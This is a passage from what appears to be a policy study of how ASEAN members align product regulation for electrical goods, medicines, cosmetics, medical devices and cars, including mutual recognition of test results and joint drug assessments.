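ASEAN members have mostly not aligned their safety rules for electrical goods. In 2016, four years after the treaty took effect, VCCI acknowledged that members still had different national standards and procedures for the same product. ASEAN's index of documents for the sector still has a separate file on each country's rules. The files for Indonesia and Laos date from May 2026, while Cambodia's dates from July 2012. There is also a list of additional requirements.

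The listings support this. Those from 2019 and 2021 refer to the 2002 arrangement, and their product schedules follow each country's own rules. The Malaysian schedule for TÜV SÜD PSB specifies IEC standards "with modification", meaning a national deviation, for fans, refrigerators and washing machines. The Thai schedule still includes a 1985 IEC standard for audio and video equipment.

Old editions of standards are a common problem. ASEAN's public register of harmonised standards includes editions from 1998 and 2000. Singapore adopts new editions faster than its neighbours. Its Consumer Product Safety Office's *List of CABs and approved scope* requires the 2020 edition of the IEC standard for refrigerators, whereas the laboratory B4T was listed to test refrigerators for Singapore against the 2010 edition. A laboratory can update its scope when its listing is up for renewal, but until then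 a manufacturer may hold a valid ASEAN test report based on an edition that the importing country no longer accepts.

### One rice cooker, two export markets

Suppose a company in Singapore wants to sell a new rice cooker in Malaysia and Viet Nam in late 2021. It has the cooker tested in Singapore, and TÜV SÜD PSB certifies it.

Rice cookers are a good product to choose because the certifier's listing covers them for both Malaysia and Viet Nam, and both countries use the same two IEC standards, a general one for household appliances and a specific one for appliances that heat liquids. Viet Nam's schedule doesn't give edition dates for these standards. Malaysia's specifies the 2010 edition of the general standard and the 2002 edition of the specific one, though for kettles it specifies the 2012 edition of the latter. The engineers need to confirm which editions each regulator applies and may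 have to add a few tests, but they can do all the testing in one laboratory.

The company avoids two more rounds of safety testing, the cost of sending samples abroad, and the wait for a slot in a foreign laboratory. For a product that might otherwise sit at a port, time may well be the largest saving.

Several steps remain in each country.

- **National approval.** The company, or its importer, still applies to each regulator. Malaysia's guidelines for lamps, for example, treat a foreign test report as support for a Malaysian certificate, not as a replacement for it.
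- **Deviations.** The cooker needs the right plug and must suit the local mains supply. Malaysia's schedule adds no modification for rice cookers, so a fan would have been more trouble.
- **Labels.** Even the 2005 treaty lets a regulator require its own registration mark.
- **Fees.** Neither agreement waives or caps what a regulator charges for its approval.
- **Market surveillance.** Each country still checks goods on sale in its own way.

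If the company had chosen Thailand, the Singapore certificate would not have helped, because TÜV SÜD PSB's Thai schedule does not include rice cookers. The company could instead have sent a sample to B4T in Bandung, whose Thai schedule does include them, at least until B4T's listing expired in February 2022. Thailand had agreed to accept that test. An exporter therefore has to find a laboratory listed for both its product and its destination, and a small firm might find it simpler to pay for a second test.

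### Do the laboratories get the same answer?

Accreditation shows that a laboratory has suitable equipment and procedures. A round-robin test checks its results directly. The organiser sends the same or nearly identical items to several laboratories and compares their measurements. If the measurements differ by more than the method's known uncertainty, at least one laboratory has a problem.

The ASEAN Centre for Energy, an intergovernmental body in Jakarta, ran such a test for lighting. It advertised for an expert in 2024 (*Round-Robin Testing for Lighting Appliances in ASEAN*), published its guidelines in May 2025 and carried out the tests that year. The exercise concerned energy efficiency, not safety, but both depend on one country's regulator trusting another country's measurements.

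A small measurement error can fail a lamp that meets the legal limit. The regional plan is to ban LED lamps that give less than 80 lumens per watt. If a lamp's true output is 82 lumens per watt and a laboratory reads 3 percent too low, it will report 79.5 and the lamp will fail, although a more accurate laboratory across the border would pass it.

Four national laboratories from Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand took part, according to the ASEAN Centre for Energy's report (2026). They measured two common products, a single-capped LED bulb and a double-capped LED tube. The organisers checked that the samples were alike and that their output was stable before sending them out. Otherwise, a difference between lamps could be mistaken for a difference between laboratories.

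The centre's public summary gives no scores, so it does not show how closely the four agreed. The ASEAN Centre for Energy's *3rd Meeting of the Energy Efficiency & Conservation Sub-Sector Network* (2026) calls the round-robin "successful" but says it covered 29 accredited laboratories. The two accounts may describe different stages or exercises. The same meeting noted that members needed more technical help to deal with "laboratory disparities", which suggests that the region's laboratories are not yet equally reliable.

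Laboratories can achieve good agreement in their test results. *110 Labs in World's Largest Interlaboratory Comparison of LED Test Labs*, by Ohno, Nara and colleagues, reports that most laboratories in a 2013 exercise were within the expected range and a few were far outside it. Four laboratories are too few to show how common such outliers are in Southeast Asia. CLASP's *Enabling Reliable Testing Capacity in Southeast Asia* describes an even smaller regional exercise, a 2019 comparison of air-conditioner tests at three laboratories, all in Viet Nam.

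The efficiency rules are behind schedule, or at least their schedule is unclear. The February 2026 summary says that members committed to compulsory limits for lamps by 2023, but the ASEAN Centre for Energy's *Guidelines of Round-Robin Testing for Lighting Appliances in ASEAN* (2025) gives the target year as 2030. By March 2026, eight members had adopted national plans for lighting.

Recognition of efficiency tests has moved slowly too. The ASEAN Centre for Energy's *Guidelines for Integration of Energy Efficiency* (2020) set out how to add efficiency to the 2002 arrangement in the short term and to the 2005 regime in the long term. Nearly six years later, the March 2026 meeting asked the centre to work out the arrangements and start the nomination of national bodies. Members already had a procedure that they had used for safety for years, but compulsory efficiency limits are new in much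 of the region and can push cheap products off the market. At the same meeting, members reported that the high price of efficient air conditioners was holding back adoption.

### How far up the ladder, and on whose ladder?

For electrical goods, ASEAN members have reached step 4 on the five-step ladder of alignment, acceptance of test results, but only for particular products, laboratories and countries. They did so without completing step 3, a common technical standard. They mostly start from the same IEC texts but use different editions and add their own changes. The 2005 treaty also specifies a common technical file (step 2), with a test report in English, circuit diagrams and colour photographs. The treaty's registration rule would come close to step 5, because it would leave regulators little to decide. But members do not generally apply it, and their regulators still run their own approval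 systems.

Much of this progress rests on the IEC's work. The Lao Trade Portal's *List of National and International Standard on Electrical and Electronic Equipment* matches each Lao standard to one IEC edition. Lao standard 14 of 2006, for instance, corresponds to a 1998 IEC standard for insulated cables. A country that hoped to export appliances outside the region would have had good reason to adopt these standards even without ASEAN, so by Downs and colleagues' measure, the shared standards are a fairly shallow form of cooperation.

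The IEC also runs the CB scheme, in which certifiers around the world recognise one another's test reports. The 2002 arrangement treats membership of the scheme as a good sign of competence. The *Recognition and Designation* page of Thailand's Electrical and Electronics Institute shows that both systems recognise the laboratory's reports. Malaysia's lamp guidelines accept CB reports and reports from other laboratories accredited within the Asia-Pacific group, so two of the three routes into Malaysia for lamps do not need ASEAN.

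The CB scheme links certifiers, and a ministry outside it can ignore their reports. ASEAN's 2002 arrangement added a commitment by the ministries, including those in small markets that might not have negotiated such a deal separately. This probably matters most for Brunei, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, since richer governments have alternatives. Singapore's 2024 list, for example, has one column for ASEAN-listed certifiers and another for a Taiwanese government inspection body, which qualifies under an agreement between the two sides' standards agencies.

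## Has ASEAN aligned the regulation of medicines?

ASEAN's members have aligned parts of how they regulate medicines, but each country still decides for itself whether to let a medicine onto its market. That decision leaves more room for disagreement than the safety tests on a rice cooker, which a second laboratory can repeat and should get the same result. A regulator has to judge whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, mostly from a file the manufacturer has put together. The members have agreed on the layout of that file and on how to carry out some of the studies in it. They have also signed arrangements to accept each other's factory inspections and one kind of study on generic drugs, and since 2017 some of their regulators have reviewed a handful of medicines together.

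### One file in four parts

ASEAN's standards committee took up the regulation of medicines in 1997, and its Pharmaceutical Product Working Group first met in September 1999, with Malaysia as chair. *Development of the ASEAN Pharmaceutical Harmonisation Scheme* (Lätzel, 2007) describes how the group works. Members compare their national rules with one another and with international guidelines. One country then leads on each topic and circulates a draft until nobody objects. Myanmar's delegates often could not attend, so they sent their views by post. The group can only propose agreed texts to higher ASEAN bodies for a decision.

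ASEAN's *Work Programme of the ACCSQ Product Working Group on Pharmaceutical* divided the drafting of a common file among four countries. Indonesia led on quality, the Philippines on laboratory and animal studies, Thailand on clinical data and Malaysia on administrative papers. The drafts had to follow guidelines from the World Health Organization (WHO) and from ICH, an international body where drug regulators and companies align their requirements. The planners wanted the common file to lead to mutual recognition.

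The working group adopted the format in 2003 and began a trial the same year. Members had until the end of 2006 to put it into full use, but they moved the deadline to the end of 2008 so that governments could rewrite their own rules. In the meantime, a company could file in the old national format, the ICH format or the new one.

The ASEAN Common Technical Dossier (ACTD) sets out where each piece of information goes. It has four parts.

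| Part | Contents | Does a generic need it? |
|---|---|---|
| I. Administrative data and product information | Application forms, labels, prescribing information | Yes |
| II. Quality | Ingredients, manufacturing process, test methods, shelf life | Yes, in less detail |
| III. Nonclinical | Pharmacology and toxicology | No |
| IV. Clinical | Studies in people | No; any comparison with the original goes in Part II |

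The ICH file puts the summary of the quality data in one module and the data in another, but ASEAN merged the two. Shun explains in *Regulatory Harmonization and Recognition Continue in ASEAN* that most medicines registered in the region are generics, and that regulators mainly read the quality section for these. The change suits those regulators, but a multinational company has to rearrange a file it has already prepared for Europe or the United States.

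This counts only slightly against Krasner's account, which would expect weaker countries to adopt the strongest market's format unchanged, because the ASEAN dossier refers companies to ICH's own guidelines on what to submit for new drugs and biotechnology products. Singapore joined ICH in 2017, and Shun reported at about that time that some ASEAN members still accepted the ICH format as an alternative. Accepting both formats saves companies work, so it is hard to count as a breach.

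### What the common file leaves open

The dossier standardises the order of information more than the amount. The quality section of the ASEAN (2016) edition covers only where data should go, and leaves the type and extent of the data to national guidance or leading international reference works.

More importantly, two countries can use the same table of contents and ask for very different amounts of nonclinical and clinical evidence. If a reference country has already approved a new drug, the applicant may be able to send summaries of its animal and human studies instead of the full reports. But an authority that wants particular reports "should ask for the necessary documents", a clause that ASEAN (2019) kept when it revised the dossier. A safety regulator needs the power to ask for more, but a company cannot tell from the common format how much it will have to send.

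A second set of texts, the ASEAN Common Technical Requirements (ACTR), does cover some of the science. NPRA's *ASEAN Registration of Pharmaceuticals for Human Use*, a page from Malaysia's National Pharmaceutical Regulatory Agency, lists guidelines on four subjects:

- how long a drug keeps
- whether a factory's process gives consistent results
- whether the test methods are sound
- how to compare a generic with the original

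Members did not apply these guidelines in the same way. If they had, one study could have served the whole region. In 2015, seven years after the deadline for full use, the working group began a WHO-supported project to help members apply the guidelines better. According to NPRA's *Joint Assessment Coordinating Group (JACG)*, the working group concluded that members were implementing or interpreting the harmonised requirements differently, and that regulators might solve this by assessing applications together.

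This was probably a better response than another guideline, because assessors who disagree about what counts as an adequate shelf-life study will quickly discover that if they read the same study at the same time.

### Factory inspections

Before approving a medicine, a regulator wants to know that the factory follows good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules on hygiene, equipment and records that keep each batch the same. Unless regulators recognize each other's inspections, a factory that sells to ten countries might be inspected by all ten.

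Under the 2009 arrangement on inspections, members must accept certificates and reports from each other's listed inspectorates. An inspectorate qualifies for the list by meeting the standard of the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a worldwide network of GMP inspectorates. As with the electrical laboratories, members can use the system before their own inspectorates qualify. All the members signed the arrangement, according to Shun.

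The members have signed a protocol to amend the arrangement, but it had not yet entered into force when the economic ministers met in September 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). The 2025 framework agreement on mutual recognition will not automatically change the older medicine arrangements, because it excludes arrangements signed before it takes effect. Only Malaysia and Singapore had ratified the framework by mid-October 2025.

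The arrangement matters most for factories inside the region, but many of the newest drugs come from elsewhere. The HIV-prevention drug Apretude, for instance, comes from a British manufacturer, according to the Selangor Journal. For such a product, an ASEAN regulator needs to trust inspectors outside ASEAN.

### When is a copy close enough?

A company that makes a generic does not repeat the original's clinical trials. It usually runs a bioequivalence study instead, which tests whether the generic delivers the same amount of drug to the bloodstream at about the same speed. Volunteers take the generic and the original at different times, and researchers measure the drug in their blood after each.

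Under the usual international criterion, the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two products has to fall between 80 and 125 percent. A generic with an interval of 91 to 108 percent passes, but one with an interval of 78 to 104 percent fails, even though its central estimate is about 90 percent, because the study has not ruled out a difference that is too large.

ASEAN's 2017 arrangement covers reports of bioequivalence studies for generic drugs. It could be the most valuable of the medicine agreements, because generics make up most of the region's registered drugs and companies could avoid repeating the studies on new volunteers in each country. ASEAN's *Key Documents* page lists a joint committee, a manual and technical papers for implementing the arrangement.

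However, a shared report helps only if both countries want the same comparison. Suppose Thailand compares generics with an original made in one factory, and Viet Nam compares them with a version made in another. A sound study for Thailand would not meet Viet Nam's requirement. ASEAN still allows for such differences, and the joint assessment form that ASEAN (2024) published lets companies add a bioequivalence study "with a country-specific comparator". Even if the laboratories trusted each other, companies would need that extra study until the regulators agreed on a comparator.

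It is hard to find out how often members use either arrangement. ASEAN may not have clear information either, since its standards committee's plan for 2026 to 2030 includes creating a way to review whether ASEAN's instruments are effective and in use.

### How a joint assessment works

*Regulatory Cooperation & Joint Assessments in ASEAN* (Ahmad, Chanprapaph and colleagues) describes two ways regulators can avoid repeating each other's work. They can sign a formal recognition agreement, which needs a legal framework and may take a very long time, or they can practise reliance, as they do in joint assessments, which follow a 2024 procedure.

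1. **Selection.** A company proposes a medicine that a reference authority, such as the European or Australian regulator, has already approved, or that has passed a WHO review. At least three ASEAN regulators must agree to take part, and one of them becomes the lead.
2. **Filing.** The company uploads the technical file once, to a platform that WHO built. It sends separate forms and fees to each country. The lead obtains the reference authority's full assessment report. Selection and filing together should take up to 60 days.
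3. **Review.** The regulators have 90 days to assess the file. The lead combines their queries into one list, and the clock stops while the company answers.
4. **Joint report.** The regulators have another 40 days to review the answers, up to 10 days for a meeting if they need one, and 10 days to finish the report.
5. **National decisions.** Each regulator then decides by its normal process. Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand allow themselves 30 working days, Indonesia and Laos 45, Brunei and Viet Nam 60, and Cambodia 90. Myanmar allows 90, or 60 in an urgent case.

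These limits add up to a little over eight months in Malaysia and about eleven in Cambodia, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. A country that did not take part can ask for the joint report later and rely on it, if its law permits.

ASEAN's 2022 version included a lighter, "expedited" route, normally for medicines that at least two reference authorities had approved. Regulators mainly had to check that the company had sent them the same file it had sent the reference authorities, and would reassess the science only if they found a reason to. Two countries were enough to start a review. EFPIA (2024), the European drug industry's federation, welcomed this route, but the 2024 revision dropped it. The remaining route requires at least three regulators to assess the entire file, although they give significant weight to the reference authority's work.

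### Seven medicines in eight years

By October 2025, ASEAN's regulators had finished five joint assessments and started two more. The table follows NPRA's *Promotion of ASEAN Joint Assessment (AJA) and Abridged regulatory pathways in Malaysia* (2025). The dates cover the joint stage, including the company's time to answer questions, but not the national approval that came afterwards.

| Medicine | Use | Countries | Lead | Joint stage |
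|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyronaridine and artesunate | Malaria | 7 | Malaysia | July 2017 – August 2019 |
| Tafenoquine | Malaria | 4 | Thailand | December 2020 – February 2021 |
| Cabotegravir | HIV prevention | 5 | Philippines | June 2022 – May 2023 |
| A monoclonal antibody | Multiple sclerosis | 6 | Malaysia | March – October 2023 |
| Dapagliflozin | Diabetes, heart failure, kidney disease | 5 | Malaysia | May 2024 – February 2025 |
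| Vildagliptin | Diabetes | 7 | Malaysia | Began June 2025 |
| Aztreonam-avibactam | Infections | 9 | Singapore | Began May 2025 |

The five reviews completed in eight years cover a tiny share of the medicines on sale in the region. At first the procedure was open only to products for priority diseases such as malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, which limited the number of reviews, but companies can now propose products outside the priority list. Reviews have also become faster, from about two years for the first to seven and nine months for the last two to finish.

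Malaysia joined six of the seven joint assessments and led four, so the system depends heavily on one regulator. Cambodia and Myanmar each joined five. Singapore joined only two, although it leads one of them. This roughly fits the idea that joint assessment appeals most to regulators with few specialists of their own. Singapore probably has less to gain from sharing the work, though it may be becoming more interested.

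Poor members take part when they get help, which is consistent with Chayes and Chayes. WHO supported all seven assessments, each time with either the Australian or the European regulator, so it is hard to know how many the members would have done with only their own money and staff.

### What one company saved

The most detailed results come from Roche, the Swiss company whose multiple sclerosis antibody went through the joint assessment procedure in 2023. *Optimizing ASEAN Joint Assessment* (Por, Taqieddin and colleagues) reports that the joint review took 175 days, excluding pauses for questions, which was longer than the official 150. Including the national step, the total was 7 to 9.5 months.

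That total counts from March 2023, when the technical review began. Roche had first expressed interest in September 2022, 13 months before the joint stage ended, and the national approvals were still to come at that point.

The company did save work. The regulators sent it one joint list of 14 questions, and individual countries added seven more. Thailand waived its own laboratory testing, and Malaysia waived a requirement for a test protocol and raw data. These waivers raise the question of whether the two countries need such requirements for every drug that a trusted authority has already approved.

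Joint assessment was quicker than the standard national procedure in all four countries that reached a decision. But it was slower than Indonesia's, Malaysia's and the Philippines' national fast tracks, some of which draw on other regulators' assessments. Thailand was the only country where joint assessment was quicker than the fast track.

Cambodia and Laos also reviewed the antibody, but neither made a national decision, because Roche had no legal entity in either country to hold the licence. Patients there did not gain access to the drug, though the assessors may have learned something useful from the review.

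Roche then tried the procedure on updates to the same medicine. *ASEAN Joint Assessment*, by Lee, Vargas and colleagues, describes two applications between October 2024 and early 2026, one for a change to the approved product and one for a line extension (a new version of it).

For the change to the product, approval time fell from 11.8 months under the standard procedure to 4.7 in Malaysia, and from 9 months to 6.3 in the Philippines. In Indonesia it rose from 2.0 months to 2.8. Regulators in the Philippines and Thailand asked no further questions at the national stage, which is strong evidence that they used the joint report as intended.

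Lee and colleagues blame Indonesia's delay on duplication. Indonesia had not written joint assessment into its national guidelines, so its regulator carried out a full local review alongside the joint one. The criticism is fair, but duplication cannot be the whole explanation, because Indonesia also ran a full parallel review of the line extension, and the joint route still saved 7.2 months, or 52 percent, in that case.

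Employees of the company that submitted the applications wrote both accounts, which cover a single drug. The second compares joint assessment only with the standard national routes and leaves out the fast tracks, which were faster than joint assessment in the first pilot.

### Indonesia's codes and other national extras

Companies can face new national requirements at any time, even long after a medicine has passed a joint review. Indonesia is the clearest example. In 2017 its drug regulator, BPOM, began a pilot of serialization, which puts a unique code on each pack so that officials can trace it and spot counterfeits. No other ASEAN member had done this. Shun, who works for the drug company Abbott, reports that BPOM chose a coding standard that differed from international practice and from the systems in China and Korea.

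Even a different code on the box may require a manufacturer to modify its packaging line. The manufacturer then has to keep Indonesian packs separate from packs for other countries. BPOM agreed to accept alternative standards after hearing objections, but by then companies were already unsure what to build.

Indonesia broke no ASEAN rule, because the common dossier does not cover tracking codes. It also had a good reason to act, since counterfeit medicines can kill. But the choice of code was close to the coordination game with the two connectors, because any widely used code would have caught the fakes and an international one was available. Indonesia's market is so large that drug companies will usually adapt to it, so its regulator had less reason to match anyone else.

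Viet Nam also updated its pharmaceutical law, and companies had to keep up with new rules on matters such as how labels should state a product's shelf life after opening. Shun adds that governments often publish the details late or not at all, so companies have to ask the regulator what a new law means.

### A treaty that would leave approval alone

ASEAN has been working on a broader agreement that might bring these pieces together. In June 2022, its health and economic ministers adopted the ASEAN Pharmaceutical Regulatory Policy, a set of guiding principles that, according to ASEAN, apply to a medicine's whole life cycle. A South China Morning Post commentary, *Asean wants to build regional health resilience*, doubted whether the members would carry it out.

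A regulatory framework followed in spring 2023. It envisaged a legally binding agreement under which members could treat national regulatory systems, or parts of them, as equivalent once those systems met common principles (ASEAN, 2023). This could have led to the top of the ladder, where an inspection or assessment by one competent regulator counts as the work of another.

The draft treaty (ASEAN, 2023) goes less far. Article 6 makes each approval a "sovereign regulatory decision" of the member state, and the draft has no general rule on equivalence. Members could add such a rule in a later protocol, and they could also turn the existing arrangements on inspections and bioequivalence into protocols.

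Several of the draft's duties are still substantial. Governments would have to give their regulators enough power and resources to do the job, share information about unsafe drugs, and make sure that companies can trace medicines through the supply chain. But the traceability article does not specify a common code, so it would not by itself prevent another dispute like the one in Indonesia. Disagreements would fall under the 2019 dispute protocol.

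Under the draft, the treaty would take effect a certain number of days after the member states gave notification, but the number was left blank. If all of them must give notification first, one slow government could delay the treaty for the rest, as Thailand did with the electrical treaty until 2012.

There is little sign that the members have completed the medicines framework treaty. The economic ministers' September 2025 statement on standards mentions the new recognition agreement and the protocol on factory inspections, but no such treaty. ASEAN's (2025) declaration on drug security cites the 2022 policy. ARISE Plus, an EU-funded programme, supported both the framework and the drafting of the treaty.

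### Whose judgement do the regulators trust?

ASEAN's common dossier for medicines leaves its ten national systems largely separate. Each authority has its own forms and fees, makes its own final decisions, and can ask for more than the dossier contains. Joint assessment has brought the authorities closer together. The Philippines approved a change to a complex biological drug without asking any questions of its own, which it would not have done if the joint report had been a formality.

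It is less clear that the regulators are relying on each other. Every medicine in the procedure has already passed review by a reference authority or WHO. For the original antibody application, Roche gave the ASEAN regulators the European and Australian assessment reports, and the national fast tracks show that several countries were willing to use such work without a joint review. Downs and colleagues would call this shallow cooperation, because the regulators were already prepared to do much of what the procedure requires. ASEAN contributes the single list of questions, the training, and a role in the review for regulators that would struggle to assess a complex drug alone.

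On the ladder of alignment, the common dossier has taken ASEAN to step 2, a shared file format. The guidelines on stability, test methods and bioequivalence partly reach step 3, because members agreed on the technical rules but interpreted them differently. The arrangements on factory inspections and bioequivalence reports are meant to reach step 4, acceptance of each other's results, but there is little evidence of how much they achieve. Joint assessment has produced real reliance, between steps 4 and 5, for five medicines. No member has agreed to accept another's approval in place of its own.

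Some members may prefer to build that trust in pairs. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore and Indonesia Signed MoU on Cross-border Medical Regulatory Cooperation* (2026) reports that the two countries' regulators signed a memorandum on sharing information about medicines in January 2026. The memorandum also supports joint assessments, which ASEAN had offered both regulators since 2017.

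## Why did some product sectors go further than others?

All of ASEAN's product sectors share the same standards committee, consensus rule and unused dispute procedure. These can't explain why electrical regulators accept many of one another's test results while drug regulators have agreed on little more than a file format and some joint reviews. Most of the explanation must lie in the products and in the people who make and regulate them.

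### Scoring ten countries in five sectors

The fullest comparison is *AEC Blueprint Implementation Performance and Challenges* (Prassetya and Intal, 2015), from the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia (ERIA). It evaluates cosmetics, cars, electrical goods, medical devices and medicines in the ten countries then in ASEAN. Research teams in each country surveyed and interviewed officials and companies. The scoring was similar to that of a 2011 review, so the results show change over three years.

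Each country could earn up to three scores per sector. ERIA gave points for completed steps and scaled the totals to 100 percent.

- **Standards (50 points).** A national consensus on revising a standard earned 30 points and public consultation 10. Comparing the old standard with the international one earned 5, and so did publishing the new one.
- **Conformity assessment (60 points).** Writing a recognition arrangement into national law earned 20, ratifying it 10, and handling proposals to list laboratories 10. The other 20 were for audits, training, publishing the rules and issuing documents in English.
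- **Technical regulations (70 points).** Writing the regional agreement into law earned 20. Ratification, guidelines, harmonised standards, competent laboratories and an alert system for unsafe products earned 10 each.

Prassetya and Intal call these weights "necessarily arbitrary", though a former ASEAN secretariat official advised on them.

| Sector | Scores in 2014 | Progress behind the scores |
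|---|---|---|
| Cosmetics | Seven members at or near full marks | Six had written the whole directive into law, and four had written in part of it |
| Medical devices | At least 90% for standards in all ten | Seven had adopted all 14 priority standards, and five had aligned their rules with the directive |
| Cars | At least 90% for standards in six | Three had adopted all 19 priority regulations |
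| Medicines | Full marks for technical regulations in four | All ten had changed their laws to fit the common dossier |
| Electrical goods | At least 80% for standards in seven | Six had adopted or accepted more than 100 of the 121 standards |

Scores rose in every sector after 2011. Myanmar's score for cosmetics regulation went from 29 to 79 percent, and the Philippines made the largest gain in preparing to recognise car tests. Viet Nam made little progress on cars and in 2014 was still adopting the same eight vehicle standards as in 2011.

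The obstacles differed between richer and poorer members. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar mostly lacked trained staff, money and laboratories. In the other countries, procedure was more often the obstacle. Indonesia sends each standard through technical committees and several rounds of consultation, and it also reported little sense of urgency. Thailand must by law publish compulsory standards in Thai, and it had adopted only 27 of the 121 electrical standards.

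### How far to trust the scores

The scores mostly measure paperwork. A country could earn 45 of the 50 points for standards before it had published anything. This may explain why all ten members scored at least 90 percent for medical devices even though three were still adopting some of the standards. No points depended on how many foreign test reports a regulator had accepted or how many unsafe products its inspectors had found.

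ERIA counted direct use of an international text as harmonisation, as ASEAN's own guidelines do. Singapore had accepted 118 of the electrical standards in this way, which may be why it had no national version of the lamp standard CISPR 15. This shortcut is sensible for Singapore, but Laos reported adopting all 19 vehicle regulations although it had no centre that could test a vehicle part against them.

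Governments also had a reason to look good, because ASEAN's economic ministers had requested the review that supplied the 2011 baseline, according to ERIA's *Mid-Term Review of the Implementation of the AEC Blueprint*. Still, Indonesia acknowledged rejecting two or three foreign electrical test reports or certificates a year, usually because the laboratory had used an older edition of the standard. Unflattering answers like this are probably more reliable than the percentages.

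In late 2016, ERIA interviewed one testing laboratory and one certifier in each of Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. *NTMs in ASEAN* (Ing, Anandhika and colleagues, 2019) reports that in many cases a listed laboratory still had to apply for accreditation in the destination country, although the electrical arrangement is meant to make that unnecessary. Two years before the interviews, seven members had scored above 80 percent for electrical conformity assessment.

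There is little newer evidence on national laws. ERIA's *Harmonization of Standards and Mutual Recognition Agreements on Conformity Assessment* (2016) covers only four ASEAN members. Ing and colleagues repeat the 2014 answers for cosmetics, cars and electrical goods. The percentages are also a poor way to rank sectors, because ERIA scored different things in each. It is safer to compare what regulators in each sector agreed to do.

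### Cosmetics: regulators gave up approving products

ASEAN's members signed their cosmetics agreement in September 2003. It offered two routes. Under the first, a country would accept another's decision to register a product, which is the top step of the ladder of alignment. The second was the ASEAN Cosmetic Directive, a set of common rules that every member was to apply from January 2008. *ASEAN cosmetics regulation*, a case study for New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE), reports that the recognition route made limited progress, which pushed the members towards common rules on the European model.

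The technical content comes from the European Union's 1976 cosmetics directive. A company that wants to sell a face cream goes through four steps.

1. It checks the formula against lists of banned, restricted and permitted ingredients.
2. It follows common rules on labels, advertising claims and good manufacturing practice.
3. It notifies the regulator in each country where it will sell the cream. It does not have to wait for a regulator to assess the product and approve it.
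4. It keeps a file of safety data, manufacturing methods and reports of harm, which inspectors can ask to see once the cream is on sale.

The third step mattered most because regulators in Thailand and Malaysia both stopped issuing approvals, so neither had to trust the other's. This removed the problem that is hardest in medicines, but it also shifted responsibility for safety to inspectors, and Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Viet Nam all told ERIA that they were short of staff, money or equipment.

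There are conflicting accounts of how fully members apply the directive. MBIE says they finished writing it into national law in 2013, after a three-year extension. But a year later, Prassetya and Intal found that Brunei, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar had only partly done so, and that Myanmar was still approving products before sale because its notification system was not running. MBIE also says that countries with no earlier cosmetics rules found the directive easier to introduce, since they had nothing to rewrite. That may be true of Singapore, which MBIE gives as its example, but three of the four countries that lagged were among the poorest members.

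National requirements still differ even where the directive is law. Ing and colleagues report that notification fees, waiting times and validity periods vary, and that only some members let companies notify online. Countries also use different formats for the product file because the directive does not set one. Thailand assigns each product a notification number for tracing, which is a fairly harmless deviation. Delay is a more serious problem. The EU keeps revising its ingredient lists, and MBIE notes that ASEAN members have been slow to follow.

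Even so, a company can sell the same formula across most of the region without asking ten authorities for permission. No other sector has come as close to this.

### Medical devices: one file, several sets of risk classes

Medical devices include contact lenses and infant incubators, so a single level of scrutiny would be too strict for some and too lax for others. The ASEAN Medical Device Directive, signed on 21 November 2014, sorts devices into four classes by risk and sets common requirements for safety and performance. It took effect in January 2015 among the members that had ratified or accepted it.

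Companies use a common submission dossier template to prepare one core file for registration in several countries. Indonesia and Thailand were already using it in 2014. It works much like the common dossier for medicines and has similar limits. RAPath's *ASEAN Common Submission Dossier Template (CSDT)*, an unofficial guide for companies, advises them to adapt the core file to each country's language and labelling rules.

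The risk classes were harder to agree on in practice. A device's class can determine the fee, the processing time and the clinical evidence a regulator requires. When members signed the directive, Indonesia had three classes and Viet Nam had two, so a company with the right file could still face different demands in the two countries. Indonesia had to amend a law to add the fourth class.

Brunei, Cambodia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand told ERIA that their rules already matched the directive. Thailand's answer was too favorable, because Prassetya and Intal also list it among the countries whose risk classes differed. Malaysia had prepared by passing a Medical Device Act in 2012 that took account of the regional requirements. Cambodia was setting up its first registration system, an advantage that MBIE also describes in cosmetics. Laos was short of money and staff. Myanmar had accepted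 all the priority standards but had no effective way to check devices against them.

These answers predate the directive's entry into force, so they describe preparation more than delay. The list of shared device standards has since grown from the 16 ASEAN had picked by mid-2013 to the 32 it counted about ten years later.

### Cars: ten years late to a common test

For cars, ASEAN borrowed regulations that the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe maintains under a 1958 agreement. Each covers one part or system, such as brakes, seat belts, tyres or exhaust emissions. ASEAN chose 19 to start with.

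By 2014 Indonesia, Laos and Malaysia had adopted all 19 UN regulations. Singapore had adopted 18, because it wanted stricter requirements for safety glass than the UN regulation sets. Thailand had adopted 15 and reported that members were working from different sets of amendments, the same problem that old editions of standards cause in electrical goods. Viet Nam had adopted 11. It struggled to meet the testing requirements and had set its own rules on matters such as vehicle weight because of the condition of its roads. Brunei was still working on all 19.

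ASEAN also planned to avoid repeated tests through a mutual recognition arrangement for type approval. Under type approval, a regulator approves a design once and the manufacturer can build any number of units to it. The arrangement covers new parts and systems but not whole vehicles.

Officials first expected to finish the automotive agreement in 2011. In 2014 they were still on the thirteenth draft, delayed by the detail of the UN regulations and by revisions to the rules of origin, which determine whether a part counts as made in ASEAN. Members signed the agreement in January 2021, according to an ASEAN presentation from about 2023. The presentation lists only 10 UN regulations for cars. It may count them differently, but it doesn't show that members have moved on to the 32 further regulations they were considering in 2014.

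### Five explanations, six sectors

The table adds health supplements, such as vitamin pills, for contrast, because the talks on them have gone so slowly. The entries on risk and local producers are rough judgements.

| Sector | How far members got | Ready external standard? | Low risk? | Organised regional industry? | Laboratory capacity | Local producers to protect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
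| Cosmetics | Common rules, with notification in place of approval | Yes, EU directive | Yes | Yes | Few tests needed before sale | Many small firms |
| Electrical goods | Acceptance of many test results | Yes, IEC | Medium | No | Uneven, but laboratories can serve other countries | Some concern in Viet Nam |
| Medicines | Common file and a few joint reviews | Yes, ICH and WHO | No | Yes | Uneven, and expert assessors are scarce | Little evidence |
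| Medical devices | Common file, partly common rules | Yes, mostly ISO | Depends on class | No | Weak in Laos and Myanmar | Small firms in Indonesia |
| Cars | Partly common rules, late agreement on tests | Yes, UN | No | Yes | Missing in several members | Yes |
| Health supplements | Shared guidelines, unevenly applied | No single one | Mostly | Yes | Uneven | Many small firms |

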